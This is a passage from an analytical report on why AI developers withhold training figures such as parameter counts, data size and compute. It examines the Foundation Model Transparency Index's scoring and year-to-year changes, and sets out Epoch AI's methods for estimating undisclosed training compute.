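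How much a disclosure would help others depends on what is disclosed. Instructions for filtering data or keeping a long training run stable could save a newcomer months. A compute total shows only how large the project is. If a government learned that a model had taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it could calculate that 20,000 chips running at the speed of DeepSeek-V3's would need about three months, which might persuade it that the project was affordable. However, an estimate within a factor of two or three would be enough for that, and research groups such as Epoch AI already publish estimates for many models.

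Secrecy could also make racing worse. Companies publish their models' test scores, so competitors have a target to beat whether or not they know how much compute the models took. A company that doesn't know how much its rival used may guess too high, as happened with the 17-trillion-parameter estimate, and spend more to keep up. Governments would also find it harder to negotiate a limit without knowing how much compute current models take.

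Sutskever's answers didn't distinguish between publishing figures and releasing models. Asked why OpenAI had become less open about its research, he said "Flat out, we were wrong" and argued that it made no sense to open-source very powerful AI. He predicted that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. A few weeks earlier, Meta's model LLaMA had leaked online, so people could run and change it without Meta's permission. Knowing GPT-4's parameter count wouldn't let anyone run the model, so the dangers of releasing weights are a poor argument for withholding the count.

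Critics replied that secrecy also creates safety risks. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. This is a good argument for describing the data, but not for disclosing the parameter count. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's right to keep its methods private, but asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes for a system they knew little about.

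Sutskever granted "merit" to the idea that more people studying models would help make them safer, and said that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this reason. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons for secrecy were good, but she objected to individual companies making the decision and wanted independent third parties to have a larger role.

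OpenAI's leaders have not been consistent about openness. In January 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's models had shaken the industry, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company would release some weights and publish some research. eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”* quotes him as saying that the company was discussing it and that he personally thought it had been on the wrong side of history, though not everyone at OpenAI agreed. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he favoured publishing research. Less than two years earlier, Sutskever had predicted that everyone would come to see open-sourcing as unwise. OpenAI still withheld the training figures for o3 later in 2025 and for GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

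Google's security reasons are narrower. An attacker who knew which websites Google collects could plant text on them to try to change how a future model behaves. That is a reason to be careful about naming smaller sources, but a token count wouldn't help the attacker, and a general description of methods would help little. Google barely gave such a description. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, it answered a question about how it acquires data by saying it uses "most of these industry methods", without saying which.

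Google also argues that outsiders could use compute and architecture figures to reverse-engineer Gemini and find security weaknesses. This is plausible for a detailed description of the architecture but less so for a rounded FLOP total, and Google doesn't explain how a total would help beyond its point about combining figures. Wan and colleagues point out that Google and Anthropic both cite security elsewhere in their answers, yet both describe how they protect their models from theft. Those protective measures are at least as sensitive as a compute total.

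Sutskever expected safety to become a more important reason for withholding figures as models improved. By 2025 models had improved a great deal, but the sentence that Anthropic repeats 27 times mentions only commercial interests, and Google mentions trade secrets first when explaining why it withholds compute. Safety may still matter inside these companies, but their public explanations give little evidence that it decides which training figures they publish.

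### Copyright lawsuits

Developers train models on large amounts of text from the web, some of it copyrighted. By March 2023, artists and the photo agency Getty Images were suing companies that make image generators. Vincent asked Sutskever whether legal liability was one reason OpenAI didn't share its training data. "My view of this is that training data is technology," Sutskever replied, adding that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

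In 2025 Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors, for $1.5 billion. An author or publisher who sues has to connect a particular work with a particular model, and a list of data sources makes that much easier. Wan and colleagues therefore count copyright lawsuits as an incentive to say little about data.

The evidence that companies act on this incentive is circumstantial, but some of it is quite good. Meta named its data sources for Llama 1 but not for Llama 2, even though it released Llama 2's weights. Since it released the weights, Meta can't have been very worried about competitors learning the model's size or strangers running it. The risk of lawsuits would explain why it withheld the sources in particular. The pattern also appears in Islam and Zaman's audit, where most open-weight models met the criterion for data size, which is of little use to a plaintiff,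 but few met the one for how the developer acquired the data.

Competition could also explain why developers that release a model's weights withhold details of its training data, since the data recipe is one of the few advantages they have left to protect. Without internal documents or testimony, outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

A company that is confident about where its data came from can have an incentive to disclose its sources, because doing so can win customers who worry about being sued themselves. IBM advertises its Granite models by contrasting them with models "trained on pirated data", and it was the only company in the 2025 index to name its licensed data sources. But a company that stays silent may have signed licences that forbid it to name the other party, rather than be hiding pirated books. Companies that explain this often get credit in the index,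 but OpenAI's answers on licensed data were just "Not disclosed".

Lawsuits are therefore a plausible reason for hiding data sources and a poor one for hiding parameters or compute.

### Compute as an advantage, and as a legal trigger

Leading companies are spending enormous sums on data centres. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies may see compute as a competitive advantage and deliberately keep quiet about it. They support this conjecture by pointing out that the models that probably took the most compute, on Epoch AI's estimates, belong to the companies that disclose the least about compute. A general concern about trade secrets would produce the same pattern. Meta is an exception, since it published a total of 7.38 million chip-hours for pretraining its Llama 4 models.

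Compute thresholds give companies another possible motive. Under EU law, extra duties apply to models above 10^25 FLOP, so a developer that published a figure of 1.1 × 10^25 would be confirming in writing that its model was covered. The developer's figure might also differ from the legal one, because either could include work, such as generating synthetic data, that the other leaves out. A cautious lawyer could well advise the company to publish nothing.

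Regulatory thresholds can't explain how the secrecy began, because OpenAI stopped publishing compute in March 2023 and the EU's AI Act became law only in 2024. They are also a weak reason to withhold figures for the largest models, which are clearly over the threshold. Withholding a figure from the public doesn't exempt a company from reporting it to a regulator. The motive would be strongest for a model near the threshold. Neither Google nor Anthropic mentions thresholds among its reasons, so for now this motive is a guess.

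### Incentives or company choice

The 2025 index found very large differences in how much companies disclose. IBM scored on all 34 questions about the data, compute and other resources behind a model, while the French company Mistral and the image-generator company Midjourney scored on none. Wan and colleagues conclude that industry-wide incentives, such as competition and the risk of lawsuits, can explain why disclosure is low in general but not why it varies so much. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), members of the same team make the stronger claim that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

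IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three companies with the highest scores, have less to lose by publishing because they are not competing to build the most capable model. IBM's $10 million model is a different kind of product from Gemini or GPT-6 Astra. The three companies also have more to gain, because they sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build products on a model and so may want to know more about it. The variation in scores is therefore evidence that companies face different incentives, but it doesn't show that incentives are unimportant.

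Wan and colleagues' own paper partly supports this objection, since it offers two explanations based on incentives. They suggest that business customers give companies a reason to disclose more. They also found that the five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored near the middle, and propose that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

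Some companies away from the frontier also withhold these figures. AI21 Labs disclosed its token count and training compute in 2024 but withheld both in 2025, while still selling to businesses. Midjourney, an image-generation company, disclosed almost nothing. Companies in similar positions behave differently, so managers must have some freedom to decide what to disclose.

Disclosure varies much less for the figures most relevant to this report. In the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer gave the compute for the final training run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused. Because the index includes no leading closed developer that published the figure, it cannot be used to determine whether publishing would have hurt such a company's business.

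DeepSeek is the closest example. It published V3's size, token count and chip-hours in December 2024, and within a few weeks its models had shaken the American industry, so publishing the figures evidently didn't stop it from competing. But DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which can pay for research out of other income, and it gives away its weights, which reveal the parameter count anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling access to their models, so DeepSeek's experience is only weak evidence that they could publish the same figures without hurting their business.

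## What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measured

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main model. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Most of the 17-point fall in 2025 occurred because the researchers scored a different set of companies. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions lost about six points on average, and that figure depends heavily on one or two of them.

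The scores for individual questions about training are more useful here than the averages, because a company can do fairly well overall while disclosing almost nothing about training.

The 2025 edition was the latest listed on the results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), at the end of July 2026. Wan and colleagues published the same edition in a journal, in a version of the paper dated 2026.

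### How the scoring works

Each edition consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. In 2025, 34 "upstream" indicators covered what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 covered the model and its release, and 36 covered what happens once people use it. A company's score is the number of indicators on which it discloses enough.

The index weights every point equally, so a company earns as much for publishing a log of changes to its model, which all 13 companies did in 2025, as for publishing its training compute. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert objected to the index in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), published the month the index first appeared. He later reviewed the 2025 indicators for the index's team.

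Two members of the team score each item separately and then discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 items, an agreement rate of 89.4%, up from about 85% in the earlier editions. Because most items earned no point, two people giving out points at random, at the rate of the first round of scoring, would have agreed about 57% of the time. The scorers' improvement over chance was about three quarters of the maximum possible, which is good but less impressive than 89.4% suggests.

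The team then sends each company its scores and invites a reply. In 2025 companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators each. Wan and colleagues report that scores rose by an average of 9.71 points at this stage, from about 31 to about 41, and that AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work its staff put into the exchange.

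The way the team gathers information has changed with every edition:

| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The team, from public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the team | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies in reports, the team for the other six | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, so new questions can't explain the rise from 37 to 58. Much of the rise came from the new reports, in which companies could publish facts that had not been public before. On average, each company did so for 16.6 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM (2024). At least four companies released new information about compute. The companies made these disclosures because researchers had asked for them.

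In 2025 the team went back to searching for public information on the six companies that didn't write a report: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. It also ran a search program built on Anthropic's model Claude 4. On average, the program found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. But it added information on at most one upstream indicator per company, so the researchers probably overlooked little that these companies had published about training.

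### Training figures in 2025

The table shows which companies earned a point for each of the main training figures. It combines Wan and colleagues' scores for each group of indicators with their counts of the companies that earned each point.

| Company and model | Model size and other basics | Data size | Compute, final run | Training time | Number and type of chips | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
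| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
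| xAI, Grok 3 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, V7 | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Companies earned an average of 26% of the available points on compute. IBM and Writer earned all nine points each, while the other eleven companies earned 12 between them. Seven of those 12 were for naming the compute provider, which could be the company itself. The eleven companies earned only five of the 88 points available for other compute disclosures. DeepSeek earned three, for its hardware, its training time and the way it divides compute among its teams. AI21 Labs earned one for hardware, and Meta earned one for carbon emissions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney earned no compute points.

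Companies averaged lower still, at 15%, on the five indicators for the properties of training data. Eight companies earned none of these points, while IBM earned all five, half of the total awarded. Five companies disclosed the amount of data, more than disclosed any other property. All of them except Writer had released their model's weights.

Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself. The 2025 edition has a single indicator that covers the model's size, components, architecture, and input and output types. A company that published the parameter count but not the architecture would get no point, so a "No" in that column doesn't necessarily mean that the size is secret, although OpenAI does keep its model's size secret.

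A company's total score is a poor guide to whether it publishes training figures. Anthropic came fourth in 2025 with 46 points, but only three of them were for upstream indicators. DeepSeek scored 32, although it disclosed its model's size, the amount of training data, the hardware and the training time. DeepSeek's documents are much more useful than Anthropic's for estimating training compute, but it got no credit for compute because the criteria require a stated total, not just figures from which a reader could calculate one.

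### How much of the fall is real

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) presents the index as a way to judge whether companies become more or less transparent over time. The paper also says the team will adjust the indicators as the field changes. These aims conflict because changing the indicators makes scores from different years harder to compare.

The team first changed the indicators in 2025. It wrote 55 new ones, reworked, merged or split older ones to produce another 36, and left nine unchanged. Wan and colleagues say they made several indicators stricter because companies had been earning points for useless answers. A company could once get credit for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but it must now list the abilities it specifically trained for. For training time, the number of weeks was enough in 2024, but in 2025 companies also had to give chip-hours.

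Other changes made points easier to earn. For several kinds of data, companies now have to name only their five largest sources. They can also earn some points by explaining why they can't answer. AI21 Labs told the team that its contracts prevented it from naming its data suppliers or saying what it paid them. According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, this answer earned a point on the payment indicator but none on the supplier indicator. The published scores don't show how much the changes lowered the average, or whether the easier indicators offset the stricter ones.

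The effect of changing the companies is easier to measure. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and six of them were also in the first:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
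| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average of the nine** | – | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores for Anthropic (43 and 46) and for Meta (28 and 31). The higher scores must be correct, because only they produce the published average of 40.69. They also match the paper's statements that Anthropic finished 11 points ahead of OpenAI and that Meta fell 29 points from its 2024 score of 60. With a score of 31, Meta ranks ninth, behind DeepSeek, although one passage ranks it eighth.

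The average for the same nine companies therefore fell by 6.1 points, about a third of the overall fall. The rest came from companies leaving and joining the index. Five companies or projects from the 2024 edition were missing in 2025: Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and BigCode, a joint project of Hugging Face and ServiceNow. They must have averaged about 63 in 2024 to bring the overall average up to 58, and one of them had the top score of 85. Their departure accounts for nearly three points of the fall. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, which accounts for another 8.5 points.

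The fall in the nine-company average depends heavily on two companies. Mistral's score fell by more than 30 points, while IBM's rose by more than 30. The average would have fallen by about two points without Mistral and about eleven without IBM.

Much of Mistral's fall could come from a change of model. The team scores only one model per company. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2024) lists Mistral's as Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download. By 2025 the scored model was Mistral Medium 3, which is available only through an API, and Mistral's upstream score had dropped from 15 to zero. People who want to know about Mistral's leading model have lost information, but the drop doesn't show that the company began disclosing less about the models it releases openly.

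Among companies that wrote their own reports, the average score fell only four points between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 edition included only these companies, while the 2025 edition also included some that refused to submit reports. In 2025, the seven companies that submitted reports averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25.

That comparison probably understates the fall, because companies with little to disclose have less reason to write a report. For the 2024 edition, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted took part (74%). For 2025, only seven of 23 submitted reports (30%). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the team that it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was wrong for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest-scoring companies all sell to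 businesses.

Some of the drop in participation reflects whom the team approached, since it contacted more companies in 2025 and included Chinese ones in the index for the first time. But Anthropic and Mistral had both written reports in 2024 and didn't write one in 2025, so there was also a real loss of cooperation. (Anthropic still discussed its scores with the team at length.)

Writing a report raises a company's score because the company can disclose new facts in it. For 59% of the upstream indicators in 2025, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. But some of the gap between 54 and 25 would exist anyway. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of those six points, compared with 3.5 for the others.

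The six companies scored in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. AI21 Labs and Amazon, which scored 25 and 12 in 2023, account for all of the net gain from 2023 to 2025. The other four, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 44.5 in 2023, 51.8 in 2024 and 38.3 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

Seven of these nine companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, so the index supports the claim that most of them disclosed less. It doesn't support a fall of 17 points, and because the indicators also changed, even the six-point fall doesn't measure how much information disappeared. Specific figures that a company gave one year and withheld the next are better evidence.

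### AI21 Labs withholds a figure it used to publish

AI21 Labs is the clearest case. It reported on Jurassic-2 for the 2024 edition, and for the 2025 edition it reported on Jamba 1.6, which had replaced Jurassic-2 as its flagship model. The 2024 answers come from Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024).

| | Jurassic-2 (2024 edition) | Jamba 1.6 (2025 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP | Not disclosed |
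| Amount of data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Not disclosed |
| Training time | 8 weeks | Not disclosed |
| Hardware | 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 Google TPU v4s | About 1,500 chips, roughly 60% Nvidia and 40% Google |
| Energy | 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours | Not disclosed |

The 2024 page marks all these answers as new disclosures. AI21 Labs had not disclosed its compute until the team asked for it, and it stopped disclosing it one edition later. The researchers had no way to make the company disclose the compute for its next model.

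AI21 did become more open with its model weights. Anyone can download those of Jamba 1.6, while the company never released Jurassic-2's. When asked about data size, AI21 instead gave the larger Jamba model's parameter counts, 398 billion in total and 94 billion active.

AI21's disclosures for Jamba were less useful for estimating training compute than those for Jurassic-2. The Jurassic-2 figures were enough to estimate its parameter count as well, but for Jamba AI21 published only the parameter count. With 94 billion active parameters, training on one trillion tokens would take about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on ten trillion would take ten times as much. AI21's answers don't show which is closer.

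None of this is obvious from the company's score, which fell by only nine points and remained the third highest in the index.

Wan and colleagues also list Meta's hardware as a case in which a company disclosed less than before. In 2024 Meta said it had used 16,000 A100 chips. In 2025 it reported a total of 7.38 million H100 chip-hours for the Llama 4 models but not the number of chips, so it lost the point for hardware. On its own, the 2025 figure is more useful than the 2024 one for estimating compute, because chip-hours include the training time. If Meta's chips ran at the speed that DeepSeek-V3's achieved, the total would come to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

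### Accuracy and precision

The scorers decide whether a company has answered a question. They don't verify the answer, so a false figure in the right units would earn a point.

AI21 Labs's 2024 answers show how little checking a point involves. The company gave its carbon emissions as "2-300 tCO2eq", which literally means anywhere from 2 to 300 tonnes. The scorers accepted this as "reasonably precise" because the first digit could be either 2 or 3, so they evidently read it as 200 to 300. They were probably right, since 200 to 300 tonnes works out to between 0.35 and 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of the energy AI21 reported, which is ordinary for a power grid. But the published answer still contains the error, so readers have to guess what the company meant.

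The compute figure, 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP, is harder to assess. If all 2,816 chips ran for the full eight weeks, it is only about 15% of what they could have done at top speed, which is 312 trillion operations a second for the A100 and 275 trillion for the TPU v4. DeepMind got 30% from older chips when it trained Gopher. AI21's energy figure also looks low, at 150 to 200 watts per chip, compared with the 378.5 watts Google measured for PaLM.

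The compute and energy figures are both about half of what one would expect, possibly because the typical chip was in use for only half of the eight weeks. Alternatively, these figures may cover a single model, while the list of chips covers everything AI21 used to train the Jurassic-2 family. The 2024 criteria required companies to state whether their total was for one training run or included others. AI21 received the point although it gave only the number.

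A disclosure can also become less precise without losing points. AI21 earned one point for an exact list of its chips in 2024 and one point for a rough description in 2025. The 2025 description puts the number of Nvidia chips at about 900 but doesn't divide them between A100s and H100s. An H100 has about three times the top speed of an A100, so even a reader who knew the training time could not calculate the compute with any confidence.

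The standard of one significant figure is loose enough to matter for regulation. A company can earn the point for compute by reporting 1 × 10^25 FLOP, which covers anything from 0.95 to 1.5 × 10^25. Since the EU's threshold is 10^25, the company could earn the point without revealing whether its model is above or below the threshold. The same rounding would hardly matter to a researcher comparing GPT-3 with a model that took a hundred times as much compute.

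The same standard is stricter on data size than the form that EU law requires. Wan and colleagues expect that law to raise scores on training data from the 2026 edition onwards, but OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra suggests that any gain will be uneven. The summary names the models that generated some of the training data, which may bring OpenAI closer to a point for synthetic data sources. But it gives the data size as "more than 10 trillion tokens", which would not earn the point for data size.

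## What model databases record, and how missing compute is estimated

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows whether a company disclosed a figure, but people who study trends in AI need the figure itself. Many of them rely on Epoch AI, which collects what developers publish and estimates much of what they don't. For the closed flagship models, Epoch lacks the parameter and token counts needed to estimate training compute with the 6ND formula, so it uses weaker methods. It doesn't trust one of these methods for the reasoning models that now lead the field.

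### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI has records of more than 3,600 models going back to 1950. It calls a model notable if the model improved on the best published results, has more than 1,000 citations, has had over a million monthly users, cost over a million dollars to develop or was historically important. It calls a model a frontier model if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out.

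An automated search looks for new models every week and staff add others by hand, but the collection is incomplete, especially for smaller models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 qualified as notable.

Each record has fields for parameter count, dataset size and training compute. DataHub, a site that republishes the data, also lists columns for post-training compute, the share of top speed that the chips achieved, and the method behind each compute estimate. The method column matters because a chart can show a developer's published figure next to one that Epoch AI inferred. The charts on Epoch AI's site include only models that have a value to plot, so a model with no known parameter count is missing from the chart of parameter counts, with no visible gap.

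### Flat parameter counts and rising compute

Stanford HAI based its 2026 analysis on a copy of the database from 12 February 2026. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and four with open-source code. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had none released. Training code usually includes a model's dimensions and settings, so readers have lost another way to work out undisclosed figures.

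Stanford HAI also found that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, while estimated training compute has kept rising. It warns that the reported counts probably understate the real growth in model size, because figures for several of the largest models are missing.

The largest models are the most likely to have no published size, so the chart can miss growth at the top. If developers withheld sizes at random, the chart would have fewer points but roughly the same slope. Suppose the three largest models of one year have 1, 3 and 6 trillion parameters, and only the developer of the smallest publishes its size. The highest point on the chart is then 1 trillion, and it would stay there the next year even if the two undisclosed models doubled in size. Stanford HAI's own chapter suggests that something like this has happened. It describes the open model OLMo 3.1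 Think 32B as having nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, which would give Grok 4 about 2.9 trillion.

Some of the flattening may be real. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024) that leading models shrank after GPT-4. As demand grew, running a model became a large part of its cost, so developers trained smaller models on more text. They also used large models to teach smaller ones, a method called distillation. Erdil's sizes for closed models are estimates, but he also cited open-weight models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, scored better overall than the original GPT-4, although both are smaller than GPT-3. Training compute can still rise if developers add text faster than they shrink their models.

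The published data don't show which of the two explanations is right. The share of frontier models with a stated parameter count or compute figure in each year would help, but neither Epoch AI nor Stanford HAI appears to publish it. The closest figure is for 2023, when Epoch AI had a compute value for 44 of 70 notable base models, or 63%. That includes its own estimates, so it isn't a rate of disclosure. The number of models with a compute value has grown by 18% a year since 2010, compared with 12% for all notable base models. A database can become more complete while developers disclose less if its maintainers get better at estimating.

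The upward trend in training compute is based on both published figures and estimates that vary widely in quality. For example, Stanford HAI says its recent comparison of American and Chinese models "cannot be fully substantiated" because the American models' developers haven't reported their compute.

### Counting the operations

If a developer states its training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise, according to its *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, usually with the formula 6ND. This method doesn't require guessing how efficiently the chips ran.

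The formula is an approximation. In one of its worked examples, Epoch AI adds up the arithmetic layer by layer for the original Transformer, a translation model from 2017, and gets 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP. With the model's 213 million parameters and about 7.5 billion training tokens, 6ND gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 38% higher. Most of the difference comes from two tables that convert words into lists of numbers. They hold 62 million parameters, but the model looks up entries in them instead of multiplying by them. Such tables hold a tiny share of the parameters in a model with hundreds of billions, so the formula is much more accurate for models that large.

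Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the parameter and token counts that Meta published. It can't do the same for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 because their developers withhold both figures.

### Multiplying chips by time

Epoch AI's next choice is to work from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%.

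In 2020 OpenAI said that training its image model iGPT-L had taken roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of 2,500 V100 chips running for a day. It didn't state the number format, which determines the chip's top speed. Epoch AI estimated the training compute at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's top speed is 125 trillion operations a second.

Now take a hypothetical run at today's scale, on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 35% utilisation. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is 7.78 million seconds, so the run would take

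100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (7.78 × 10^6) = 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

An outsider might know the number of chips from a press release but have to guess the rest. The table shows how total compute changes with the length of the run and the utilisation.

| Length of run | 30% utilisation | 35% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 90 days | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
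| 120 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^26 |

The highest total is 3.3 times the lowest. The H100 is also twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so an outsider who guessed the wrong number format could be off by another factor of two. The evidence for the typical utilisation range is also limited, as Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models in its analysis of why training compute has grown.

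The number of chips may be the least certain input. Reports about a data centre describe what a company has built, but the company may use part of it for experiments or customers during a training run.

Electricity use gives a rough check on the size of a cluster. Epoch AI's method allows 700 watts for each H100, then multiplies that by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.08 to cover cooling and other losses in the building. The hypothetical cluster would need about 138 megawatts. A power supply that large is hard to hide, but an outsider who knows about it still has to guess which chips are using it and what they are doing.

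Sometimes compute can be estimated only from training cost. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Mistral Large from its reported training cost and a chip rental company's prices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, from which it estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

### Comparing benchmark scores

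When Epoch AI knows neither the data nor the hardware used to train a model, it may estimate the compute from the model's scores on several standard tests. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using other models whose compute it knows. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute that matches the model's score, and takes the median of these estimates.

Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating each one's compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24, and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, which used 3.8 × 10^25.

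These tests probably make the method look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI can run them only on models whose developers disclosed enough. A developer may withhold details partly because it has found a better way to train. Developers also learn to get higher scores from the same compute, so curves fitted to older models overestimate the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI tried to limit this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because that model came out later than the others.

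Scores can even put models in the wrong order of training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, although it is newer and more capable. Grok 4 seems to be the opposite case. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

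Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to estimate training compute when developers disclose almost nothing, but it doesn't do this for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. These models use extra compute while answering, so their scores may relate differently to training compute. The method is therefore unsuitable for GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model and the flagship of the most secretive developer.

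### Confidence labels and the count above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI labels each record "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". The labels are meant to give a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate for Confident records, 10 for Likely and about 30 for Speculative. The factors apply in both directions, so the top of a Speculative range is roughly 1,000 times the bottom. Each record has a single label for size, data and compute, based on whichever is least certain, so a model with a reliable parameter count but a very rough estimate of compute would be labeled Speculative.

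Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative record, because the estimate of its training compute, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, the label allows anything from about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly twice the compute used for GPT-3, to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. People who follow the field would not take either extreme seriously, so the label is more useful as a warning that the estimate is uncertain than as an error range.

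Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP. The version that runs to about mid-2025 has 33 models, and Epoch AI names another 22 that it thinks fell short but can't rule out. Only one of the 33 figures, for Inflection-2, comes directly from the developer's own statement of compute. This list uses slightly different labels, and sorting it by developer shows where the uncertainty lies:

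| Developer | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 0 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| All other developers | 9 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

Every Speculative entry belongs to one of the three big closed developers, and none of their models has a High-precision estimate. For eight of the ten Speculative entries, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI gives no number at all. It infers that they passed 10^25 FLOP from their performance and from the amount of hardware their developers had. (GPT-4 appears here as Low-precision, despite being the documentation's example of a Speculative record.)

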